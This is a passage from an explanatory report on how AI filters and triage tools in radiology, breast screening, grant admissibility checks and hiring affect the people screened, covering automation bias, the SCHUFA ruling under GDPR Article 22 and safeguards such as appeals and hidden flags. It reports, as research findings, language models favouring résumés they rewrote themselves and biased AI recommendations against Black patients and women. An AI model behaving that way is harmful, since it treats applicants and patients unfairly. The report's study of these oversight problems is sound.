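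*Artificial Intelligence Tool for Detection and Worklist Prioritization Reduces Time to Diagnosis* (Topff, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2023) gives waiting times for the cases the AI missed. The cancer centre it studied had a large backlog of routine chest scans, a few of which showed a blood clot that nobody had suspected. Before the centre used AI, half of the scans with a clot waited more than five days for a radiologist to open them. With AI, the median wait for the 34 scans with clots that it flagged was 62 minutes. The four scans with clots that it missed waited between 21 hours and almost nine days.

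Four cases are too few to show whether the AI made those patients wait longer than before, since waits of several days were already normal. But the gap between flagged and missed cases was far greater than in the example of Maria and David, because flagged scans skipped nearly all of the centre's backlog. The AI also helped radiologists see the clots. They had missed 45% of them in their reports before the centre used AI, but only one in 38 afterwards.

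The software failed to process another 7% of the scans during the AI period, and the study left these out of its results. Two of them showed clots. A scan that the software can't process gets no flag, so it presumably waits with the scans that looked normal. The patient gets no notice of the failure.

Reading each scan faster can shorten the wait for everyone in the queue, which reordering alone can't do. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore hospital study in which AI both sorted chest X-rays and drafted the reports. The median time a radiologist spent on a report fell from two minutes to about half a minute. Average turnaround fell from 711 minutes to 42 for critical X-rays, and from 826 to 88 for normal ones.

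Those figures probably overstate what patients would gain. The radiologists had reported the same X-rays without AI at least four weeks earlier, and the researchers measured turnaround from the start of a reporting session, not from when the patient had the X-ray. Still, if AI drafts had cut the reading time in David's hospital by even a fifth, his wait would have fallen well below the original 90 minutes.

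### When a faster report doesn't bring a faster diagnosis

A trial in England tested AI triage of chest X-rays requested in primary care, mostly by family doctors. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays from five National Health Service trusts. On randomly chosen days, the AI moved X-rays that looked abnormal up the reading list, and on the other days it left the order alone. Staff writing the reports could see the AI's findings every day of the trial, so it measured only the effect of changing the order.

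| Median time from the X-ray | AI changed the order | AI left the order alone |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The median time to CT is longer than the median time to diagnosis because many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray. When the researchers counted only scans done within 14 days, the median time to CT was eight days in both groups.

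The most likely explanation is that patients who got through the first queue sooner then joined another one. Across England, the typical wait for a chest CT was about 15 days, so saving 13 hours on the report made little difference. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested a bigger change. A radiographer reported the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

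Strokes are different because a specialist team is ready to act as soon as it hears of a case. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which AI detection of blocked brain arteries was associated with notifying the team 22 minutes sooner. The procedure also started 23 minutes sooner after arrival at the hospital, so the time saved in notification was not lost before treatment.

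In the English trial, the AI also classed the X-rays of 55 of the 558 people with lung cancer as normal. In 22 of these cases the human reader reported an abnormality, and the median time to diagnosis was 50 days, compared with 38 days when both the AI and the human reader found one, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other 33 cases the human reader also reported the X-ray as normal, and the median time to diagnosis was 177 days.

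The researchers combined both kinds of day for this analysis, so the AI hadn't changed the order for many of these patients. A tumour that neither a person nor a machine can see on an X-ray will also usually take longer to find, so the 177 days shouldn't be blamed on the AI's sorting.

In this service, sorting had little influence on patients, as its defenders say, but it also did little to help them, and Woznitza and colleagues recommend leaving it out of similar services. A hospital that expects AI triage to save lives can't also assume that patients whose cases the AI misses will come to no harm.

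### One reader or two in breast screening

The best evidence for AI routing comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with almost 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Those scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

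This reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, while screening found 29% more cancers (Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*). Finding more cancers is not always good for patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due (or within two years of a woman's final screening). If the single readings were missing dangerous cancers, many of them should have appeared in this period.

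Interval cancers did not increase in the AI group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in that group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading, or about 82 women compared with 93. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89). Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and it correctly cleared the same share of healthy women in both.

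The lower rate of interval cancers could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did.

MASAI also can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the detection help. Dropping the second reader may have caused some misses that the AI's help with detection more than made up for. This doesn't matter for a screening programme that adopts both, but one that wanted only the routing, to save money, couldn't rely on this trial.

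The mild consequences of a low score probably help explain why the routing was safe. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so a woman whose cancer the AI scored too low lost only the second opinion. By contrast, the grant applicants whom CRANE's AI rejected got no human reading at all.

A software update can also change the share of cancers that get two readings. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of the MASAI software on past mammograms. The version used in the trial gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would have cut the share of these cancers that went to a single reader from about 13% to 6.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers.

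Software can affect how closely radiologists read a scan even if the number of readers stays the same. In the German screening programme, radiologists spent less time on mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. This saves time on the many healthy women, but a cancer wrongly tagged as normal may get a quicker look than it would have without AI.

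### Who gets extra care

Triage can also control access to something scarce. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines the best-known case, an American algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offered extra help, such as more attention from nurses. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors could consider others with fairly high scores. Patients with low scores still received ordinary care.

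The algorithm accurately predicted the cost of a patient's future care without using race. The developer used that cost as a stand-in for need, but it understated the need of Black patients. Their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

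The researchers then trained models on the same data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. With the same patients and number of places, changing the target would have nearly doubled the share of the programme's places for which Black patients qualified.

A more accurate algorithm wouldn't have fixed this problem, unlike David's. Perfect cost predictions would still have ranked a sick patient who rarely saw a doctor below a healthier one who went often, so the hospital could have audited the predictions every year and found nothing wrong.

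The developer worked with the researchers on a new version that combined predictions of health and cost. In tests, it reduced their measure of bias by 84%. In October 2019, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, the developer's parent company, to show that the algorithm didn't discriminate or to stop using it. In 2024, the US health department adopted a broader rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from such tools. As adopted, the rule covered any tool that supports clinical decisions, so a hospital couldn't avoid it by showing that its software only sorted patients.

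## What people do after the filter

Premise 3 is that people who decide after the check can correct its errors. Someone reviewing the stopped cases could let through those that were wrongly stopped, or the people who decide the merits could allow for good cases that never reached them. Both corrections depend on how people behave once the software has produced a result.

### How often people accept wrong advice

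*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can make people act on bad advice and overlook problems the system failed to flag. A reviewer of rejected cases mostly risks acting on bad advice. For example, the software may wrongly report that a letter is missing, and the reviewer may confirm the rejection without checking the file.

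Recent experiments differ widely on how common this is. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they weren't very good at distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones. But the wrong suggestions didn't make them less accurate than people without help. The questions were hard, and those who rejected a wrong suggestion still found the right answer only 29% of the time. An admissibility check, by contrast, usually has only two answers, so a reviewer who rejects a wrong flag is automatically right.

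Medical experts did better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample before seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a right answer in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make them give up right answers more often, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

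That 7% isn't comparable with the 61%, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in a fifth of them, for example, about a third of its mistakes overturned a correct judgement. The experts had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which probably helped them resist its mistakes.

Some of the research may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none.

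Judges don't simply obey software either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and others in which they often overrode the software. (Even the 70% doesn't prove deference, since the judges might have made many of the same decisions without the tool.)

The most encouraging evidence comes from a field experiment in child protection, also titled *Better Together*. The social workers in it decide which reports to investigate, so they run a filter themselves. Without a risk score, they failed to investigate some children who would have scored high and who later came to significant harm. When the social workers had the score, the researchers found no significant expected benefit from relying on it slightly more, so the workers seem to have given it about the right weight.

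Professional experience doesn't always stop people from following biased AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany advice on hiring or lending decisions, some of it from a fair AI and some from a biased one. The professionals followed 55% of the advice whether or not the AI was biased. *BiasLab* (2026) cites another experiment in which people chose the candidates favoured by a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups.

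These rates matter less if the filter rarely errs. In the earlier example of a funder whose AI wrongly stops ten applications per round, a reviewer who rescued eight of them left an expected loss of 0.2 of a grant. A reviewer who accepted 61% of the wrong flags would rescue about four, and the expected loss would triple to 0.6, which is still small for a funder that makes about 90 awards.

### Why reviewing a flag differs from judging afresh

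An experiment with MIT Solve's competition for social entrepreneurs comes closest to testing the review of an admissibility check. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, had GPT-4 screen 48 submissions against five criteria. A submission had to be complete and intelligible, have at least a prototype, address the challenge, use technology, and be good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The last criterion is plainly about merit, and the others are closer to admissibility. (MIT Solve's screeners considered even the first one subjective, because it also asked whether the application was "appropriate".)

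The researchers then asked 228 people to screen the submissions, sometimes alone and sometimes with the AI's recommendations. Screeners working alone failed 38% of the submissions that the AI would have failed. They failed about 60% of them when they could see the AI's recommendation, and about 65% when it also gave a written explanation.

Many of the submissions that screeners no longer let through probably deserved to fail. In a later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report that screeners with AI outperformed those without it. Screeners followed the AI more often when it explained its recommendations, but their decisions were no better than with recommendations alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version of the study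 in which explanations led screeners to reject more submissions that an expert panel would have advanced, and only recommendations without explanations improved decisions.

So a reviewer can become more accurate overall and still rescue fewer of the cases that need it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, offer an explanation. They compared two designs for helping 290 people make decisions, one that recommended an answer and one that had people assess hypotheses. Overall performance was the same, but people who saw recommendations required less evidence before reaching a conclusion, and this changed which errors they made. Experts were as susceptible to this as novices.

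A reviewer who would normally search the whole file before declaring a letter missing may therefore only glance at it once the software has marked the letter missing. The AI's verdict seems to matter more here than its help with finding evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), evidence collected by an AI helped people check factual claims when the AI's verdict was right, and did no harm when the verdict was wrong, as long as people didn't see that verdict.

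The reviewer also sees an unusual mix of cases. A clerk who judges all 1,000 applications finds that most are in order. Someone who reviews only the 110 that the software flagged may find that 100 are faulty, and after 30 correct flags in a row it's natural to expect the 31st to be correct too. Without unflagged files for comparison, the reviewer may not notice that the software accepted the same kind of letter from other applicants.

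Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. If one flag in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who confirms every flag without checking is right 99.5% of the time, and a manager would have trouble telling that reviewer from a careful one.

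If people review only the cases the AI flags, they can reverse exclusions but not add any, so even a careless review does no harm compared with the filter alone. But it isn't a substitute for the human check that the AI replaced.

### The option to send a case through

Someone reviewing rejections has an easier task than most people in these experiments, because they don't have to find the right answer. They only need enough doubt to send the case on to somebody else. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, for example, one reviewer's reasonable doubt is enough. A cautious reviewer will send a case on if that takes one click and rejecting it might deny a good researcher a grant.

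Some experimental evidence supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labelling of data and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An institution should therefore get more rescues if it makes rescue easier than rejection.

The MIT Solve experiment suggests that making cases easy to rescue isn't enough. Passing a submission only sent it to the next stage, and it took slightly less work than failing it, because screeners had to select a reason when they failed one. Yet access to the AI made screeners nine percentage points more likely to fail a submission. A countdown gave them two and a half minutes for each one, which may have left little time to question the AI. No published experiment appears to vary how easy it is to rescue a case from an admissibility check, so the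 size of the benefit is a guess.

A reviewer can rescue a case with a click, but this may be expensive for the institution, which has to pay for another full assessment. If reviewers rescue every doubtful case, the filter saves little work, and a manager who bought it for that purpose may start to discourage rescues. A high rescue rate also doesn't mean that people are rescuing the right cases, since none of the 65 proposals rescued at "la Caixa" won a grant.

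MIT Solve now uses a version of its tool in real screening. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that the tool labels each submission "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review", and that staff decide only the "To Review" cases. They rejected between 59% and 73% of these, depending on the subject. They also audited 80 submissions that the AI had passed or failed by itself, and agreed with it on 70. The AI had failed a submission that staff passed in only two of the ten disagreements, and on a second look staff decided that the AI had been right about one of them.

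This is a good result, although MIT Solve doesn't say how many of the 80 the AI had failed, so nobody can calculate the rate of wrongful exclusion. The AI's reasons were much less reliable than its decisions. When people and the AI both failed a submission, people considered at least one of the AI's reasons wrong 53% of the time. An applicant who gets a wrong reason could spend a week changing something that was already acceptable.

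### Applicants whom recruiters never considered

The people who make the final decision might still compensate for a filter, even if nobody reinstates the cases it stopped. Hiring is the best place to look for this, because some studies follow candidates through several stages. The AI in these studies ranks or interviews candidates, which is a much stronger role than checking admissibility, so the size of its effects doesn't carry over to a completeness check. But the studies show how people treat candidates whom the software left out or marked down, and people could easily behave similarly when the reason is a missing form.

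*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), the current version of *Better Together*, reports two randomised experiments with an AI that interviews applicants for junior technical jobs. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that developed the AI.

In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed the AI interview. All recruiters saw each applicant's résumé and a score for it, and some also saw the AI's report on the applicant. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed the shortlisted applicants. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed this interview, compared with 29% of the others. The AI had excluded nobody at this stage, so the improvement came from better information.

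In the second experiment, the researchers invited a random 25,536 of the 34,493 applicants for one job to the AI interview, which takes 30 to 40 minutes. Only a quarter completed it. Recruiters still received the applications of the 19,133 people who didn't, and could shortlist any of them, but in practice didn't consider them, so these applicants had almost no chance of the job.

The applicants who dropped out had résumé scores only 1.4 points lower on average, on a scale of 100, and their predicted chance of passing the interview did little to explain who dropped out. If skill and dropping out were unrelated, about three-quarters of the most skilled applicants were in the group that recruiters ignored. Some of the dropouts may not have wanted the job much. Five months later, 16% of a sample of them had reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 22% of those who had completed the interview,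 which suggests that the dropouts were searching less actively.

Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. Nineteen from the AI group passed the final interview, compared with 12 from the other group, though with so few finalists this difference could be due to chance. The AI stage may well have been a success by the employer's standards. It was also highly influential, and the hiring manager did nothing to offset that, because there were more good candidates than before and no sign that good applicants were missing.

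One part of the AI interview resembles an eligibility check. The job required three programming skills, and the AI found that 21% of interviewees had listed at least one of them on their résumé but could not demonstrate any proficiency in it. An independent developer agreed with 96% of a sample of these ratings. AI can therefore be good at verifying a stated requirement, even if people then give too little attention to applicants who never took the AI interview.

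Recruiters may not realise how much they rely on AI tools. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States who had used generative AI in their work. Most felt they alone made the hiring decisions. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" one said. But another recruiter, whose company's AI did the first screening, saw no need to double-check the applicants it had filtered out. A third said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome.

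The 22 agreed to take part after the researchers had contacted hundreds of people, so they may not be typical. But their accounts fit the second experiment well.

### Looking beyond the list

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, can search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and a list of 100 candidates recommended by AI. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed almost 59,000 vacancies there to see whether women and men in the database had the same chance of being chosen. They divided a woman's chance by a man's, so a ratio of 1 means the chances were equal and 0.7 means a woman's chance was 70% of a man's.

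| How candidates were chosen | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching the database without using the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters searching the database after using the list | 0.88 |

Recruiters who chose from the AI's list corrected part of its imbalance, but women did slightly worse than when recruiters ignored the list. The best results came when recruiters looked at the list and then searched for more people themselves. The ratio was 0.85 across everyone they contacted, from the list and from their own searches.

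This is decent evidence for premise 3, because people did make up for a distorted pool. They could do so because they had easy access to the rest of the database, whereas a grants committee receives only the admitted proposals. The comparison also wasn't randomised, since recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list and may have used it for different kinds of jobs. The ratio doesn't account for how qualified the candidates were.

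*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits a shortlisting process in which nobody records the cases left out. Analysts at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, turn an employer's requirements into keywords and filters, search a commercial platform called TalentClue, and draw up a shortlist from the results. The audit examined about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

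Analysts shortlisted a smaller share of women than men for some types of job. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, they shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men. For full-time jobs, the figures were 9.0% and 11.9%. Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so the process would look fair to women if someone checked only those figures.

Later decisions may have evened out some of the differences. The gaps between age groups, for example, were smaller in hiring rates than in shortlisting rates. It's hard to say more because the records don't include candidates' skills or experience, and the agency doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions.

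The audit also can't show whether the gaps came from the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates. TalentClue doesn't disclose how it matches and ranks people. It lets analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of whether they do, which keywords they use or which candidates a search leaves out. An analyst who suspected that a search had missed good people would therefore have had no list to check.

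Some distortions would be hard to notice even with better records. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, researchers had several language models rewrite 2,245 human-written résumés and then evaluate both versions. Most of the models favored their own versions, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. If 20% of the applicants who wrote their own were shortlisted, about 25% to 32% of those who used the employer's model would be.

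An interviewer who meets the shortlisted candidates would see qualified people with well-written résumés and have no reason to suspect that equally good people were missing. The study used models from around 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. This bias should hardly affect a page-count check, but it could affect a check of whether an application is intelligible or fits a theme.

### The SCHUFA judgment

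European data protection law raises the question of how much a person must be involved for a decision to count as human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

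An institution might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered such an arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain it, the agency disclosed only the score and the general method, and treated the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since the bank had refused the loan.

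The Court disagreed, holding that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score and that SCHUFA's scoring was automated processing. The score also had a significant effect, because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

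The Court was largely concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action had counted as a decision, the applicant could have asked the bank to explain it, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain an automated decision. Treating the score as a decision gives that duty to SCHUFA, which has the information.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet Austria had actually used their data, and that a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court has to weigh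 the competing interests.

The other ruling came from Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, two weeks after SCHUFA. Austria's employment service had developed an algorithm that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work, and its advisers were supposed to make the final assessment. The court applied the SCHUFA reasoning and sent the case back to examine more closely how far the score determined what advisers did. The case is especially relevant to admissibility checks because the algorithm and the advisers belonged to the same institution, whereas SCHUFA and the bank were separate.

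### Whether a failed admissibility check is an automated decision

If software closes a file without anyone looking at it, Article 22 can apply without relying on the SCHUFA judgment. Suppose a benefits office's software wrongly finds that a claimant sent no proof of address, and rejects the claim. It has processed personal data and left the claimant without a benefit. Article 22 doesn't require a prediction about the claimant, because it covers automated processing "including profiling", not only profiling. Rejecting a grant or job application probably also affects the applicant significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

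A notice asking the claimant to send the document again probably wouldn't be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, unless the delay made the claimant miss a deadline. The article also protects only individuals, so it wouldn't help a small company whose funding application the software rejected.

The harder case is an office where the software flags the file and an employee closes it. Under the AI Act, having a human reviewer isn't enough to take a system out of the high-risk class, but the reviewer's role can determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If the employee confirms every flag without opening the file, the situation closely resembles SCHUFA. The screeners in the MIT Solve experiment overrode more than a third of the AI's recommendations to fail a submission, so they drew on it much less strongly than the German banks drew on their scores.

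However, the share of flags that people confirm isn't enough to settle the question. A careful employee who opens every file will still confirm 99% of the flags if 99% are correct. A court would also need to know whether employees had the time, information and authority to disagree, and whether they ever did. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that simply adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025).

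There are also reasons to doubt that the SCHUFA reasoning covers the simplest checks. The judgment concerned a prediction about a person's future behaviour, and a note that page 11 exceeds the limit is not such a prediction. The gap in protection is also smaller if one institution both runs the software and closes the file, because the applicant knows whom to ask. The opposing argument is that a false flag that ends an applicant's case does just as much harm when the software is simple, and the Austrian ruling suggests that a single institution can be covered. The Court of Justice doesn't seem to have ruled on an admissibility check, so both readings remain open.

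Even if Article 22 applies, it doesn't necessarily forbid the check. A public body can often rely on a law that authorises automated decisions. Where the institution relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a person to intervene. This could rescue an application, since the applicant can point to the letter on page 14 that the software missed. But applicants are unlikely to ask if they don't know that software rejected them, and the reviewer will already have seen the flag.

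## Design choices that reduce the filter's influence

People who make decisions after the filter has run don't reliably correct its errors, and applicants often don't know there is anything to contest. But an institution can still choose what happens when the filter makes an error, and most of the choices below work with its existing model.

### What happens when a case fails

Suppose a grant programme receives 1,000 applications and makes 50 awards. AI checks whether each application contains the required documents, and wrongly flags 40 complete ones. If its errors have nothing to do with merit, about two of those 40 applicants would have won. Whether they still can depends on what the programme does with a flagged file:

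| What a flag leads to | Assumption | Expected awards lost to the 40 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Return for correction | 90% of applicants reply in time | 0.2 |
| Referral to a person | Staff spot six in ten of the errors | 0.8 |
| Delay | The programme still decides all applications together | 0 |
| Rejection | Nobody appeals | 2 |

The AI is equally accurate in every row, but rejection costs ten times as many awards as return for correction.

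Returning the file works well here because applicants know whether they sent the letter. It doesn't help applicants who missed the deadline, and it depends on people replying, which many didn't do in the Medicaid renewals. If only half of the 40 applicants replied, the programme would lose one award instead of 0.2, which is more than it would lose with referral. A careful programme would therefore have staff open the files of applicants who haven't replied.

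Referral to staff suits conditions that the applicant can't change, such as a limit on years since the doctorate. It takes staff time, and staff will confirm some of the filter's errors because of automation bias.

Delay is harmless only if nothing the applicant needs runs out in the meantime. If the programme funds good applications in order of arrival until the money is gone, holding one for three weeks for a second look can have the same effect as rejecting it.

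A milder option is to let AI suggest a reading order and exclude nobody. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this with CVs on a Dutch platform for academic jobs. A hiring committee labels a few CVs as relevant or irrelevant, and the tool reorders the rest after each label. In a test on 300 artificial CVs, half of them relevant, a committee using the tool would have had to read 49% of the CVs to find 95% of the relevant ones, compared with 95% of the CVs in an arbitrary order.

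The reading order excludes nobody if the committee reads every CV, but then it doesn't save any reading. If the committee stops halfway, the order acts as a filter, and the committee misses about seven of the 150 relevant CVs.

The test had a flaw that other institutions could easily repeat. The AI that wrote the CVs made the stronger candidates' CVs longer, so sorting by length alone put the best 75 at the top. The main result held when the researchers generated new CVs of similar length. They also found that asking the committee to label the CVs with the least certain predictions could make the tool counterproductive. After 120 labels, the committee would have had to read 82% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant CVs, compared with 65% with no labels, because the tool kept selecting CVs the committee could otherwise have skipped.

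### Software that may admit but not exclude

An institution can limit software to favourable decisions, as Canada's immigration department, IRCC, does for visitor visas. The department uses a similar tool for visitor records, which let people extend a stay. Officers still approve most of the applications the tool leaves to them, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

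In an admissibility check, a favourable decision only sends the application on to the reviewers. Suppose the AI in the grant programme flags 140 files, of which 100 lack a document and 40 are the complete ones it flags wrongly. It admits the other 860, and staff check the 140, which still saves 86% of the checking. If the AI admits a file with no budget, a reviewer will probably notice. That error mostly affects the institution, whereas a wrongful exclusion affects the applicant.

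This works less well for the merits decision in a competition, because if software grants some of the 50 awards, fewer are left for the other applicants. Officers may also become suspicious of the remaining files, knowing that none of them looked routine. Conversely, a peer review of a work-permit model, published by IRCC, warned that officers might be less strict in the later security check and final decision if they knew that the model had found the applicant eligible.

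An institution that lets software exclude applicants can make exclusion harder, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does by requiring three models to agree. The benefit shrinks as the models' errors overlap more. If each model wrongly fails 10% of good applications, all three would fail 0.1% of them if their errors were independent, but 10% if their errors were identical.

Requiring all three models to agree before filtering out an application lets more unsuitable applications through. If each model independently catches 70% of them, all three catch only 34%, so the filter saves about half as much work as a single model would.

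An institution should set the filter's threshold by counting the good cases it would reject, not by overall accuracy. In the Indian funding programme that Nagarajappa and colleagues studied, a tool that rejected all 959 proposals would have been 66% accurate, because the committee rejected 66% of them.

### Hiding the flags from reviewers

Reviewers can't defer to the AI's flags if they can't see them. The grant programme could mix its 140 flagged files with 140 unflagged ones chosen at random, and ask staff to check all 280 without telling them which were flagged. Staff would then see plenty of complete files, and the programme could also estimate how many incomplete ones the AI had let through. At ten minutes per file, this would take about 47 hours, instead of 23 for the flagged files alone.

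Adding fewer unflagged files takes less work but gives less protection. In the "la Caixa" trial described by Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, only 13 of the 229 proposals that reviewers read had no flag from any model. A reviewer who assumed every proposal had been flagged by at least one model would have been right 94% of the time.

Hiding the flag also withholds a useful hint, since the reviewer can use "no letter found" to decide where to look. A compromise is to have reviewers record their own finding, then show them the flag and let them change their minds.

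Stanford Impact Labs did something similar with a whole selection round, running it as usual and showing key decision-makers the AI's reports only at the end, before they settled the final shortlist. The reports included points about marginal proposals that human reviewers had missed. This saved no reviewing time, so it suits a funder that wants AI to catch people's mistakes more than one that wants fewer reviewers. There appears to be no published experiment on how many more errors reviewers catch in an admissibility check when they can't see the AI's flags.

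### Reasons and appeals

Applicants can correct many of the software's mistakes if they know what it found. An applicant told that the file contains no letter from the host university can reply at once that it is on page 14, but wouldn't know to do so if told only that the application "did not meet the requirements".

The notice should also say that software did the check. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that people whose visa applications IRCC refused or delayed often couldn't tell whether automated sorting had affected their case. IRCC keeps its rules internal to help prevent fraud. That concern is reasonable for rules that look for risky applicants, but much less so for a completeness check, because applicants who know the rules can use them to send all the required documents, which is what the institution wants.

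Giving reasons is harder when the software comes from a vendor. Brännström and colleagues point out that "Why was the candidate rejected?" is a question about a whole process, not just an algorithm. The vendor may know how the software read a driving licence, while the employer knows whether anyone looked at the file afterwards. Neither can give a full answer alone, so the employer should secure access to the vendor's records when it buys the software.

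An appeal can be simple. Canada uses a machine-learning model in administering Employment Insurance, its unemployment benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, officers go ahead with recalculating a claim if the claimant asks about the file.

Appeals help only the people who make them, though. If a quarter of the 40 wrongly rejected grant applicants appeal and all of those appeals succeed, the programme recovers an average of half an award out of the two it would have lost. A low number of appeals could mean that the check is accurate or that applicants have given up.

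### Who controls the criteria

A small change in the AI's instructions can change who passes. For example, a Brazilian appeal might pass if the AI is asked whether it "addresses" a ground, but fail if the AI is asked whether it "specifically refutes" that ground. Someone with authority over the admissibility rules should therefore approve changes to the instructions. At IRCC, lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review the rules before the tools use them, and the system can't adopt new rules by itself. IRCC also requires testing before it changes an existing system.

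Approval takes time, which is a problem when the change would fix an error that is excluding people. A committee may also approve a sensible-looking sentence without realising how it will affect results. One precaution is to run the new version on last year's 1,000 files and read every file whose result changes, which would take an afternoon if there were 15.

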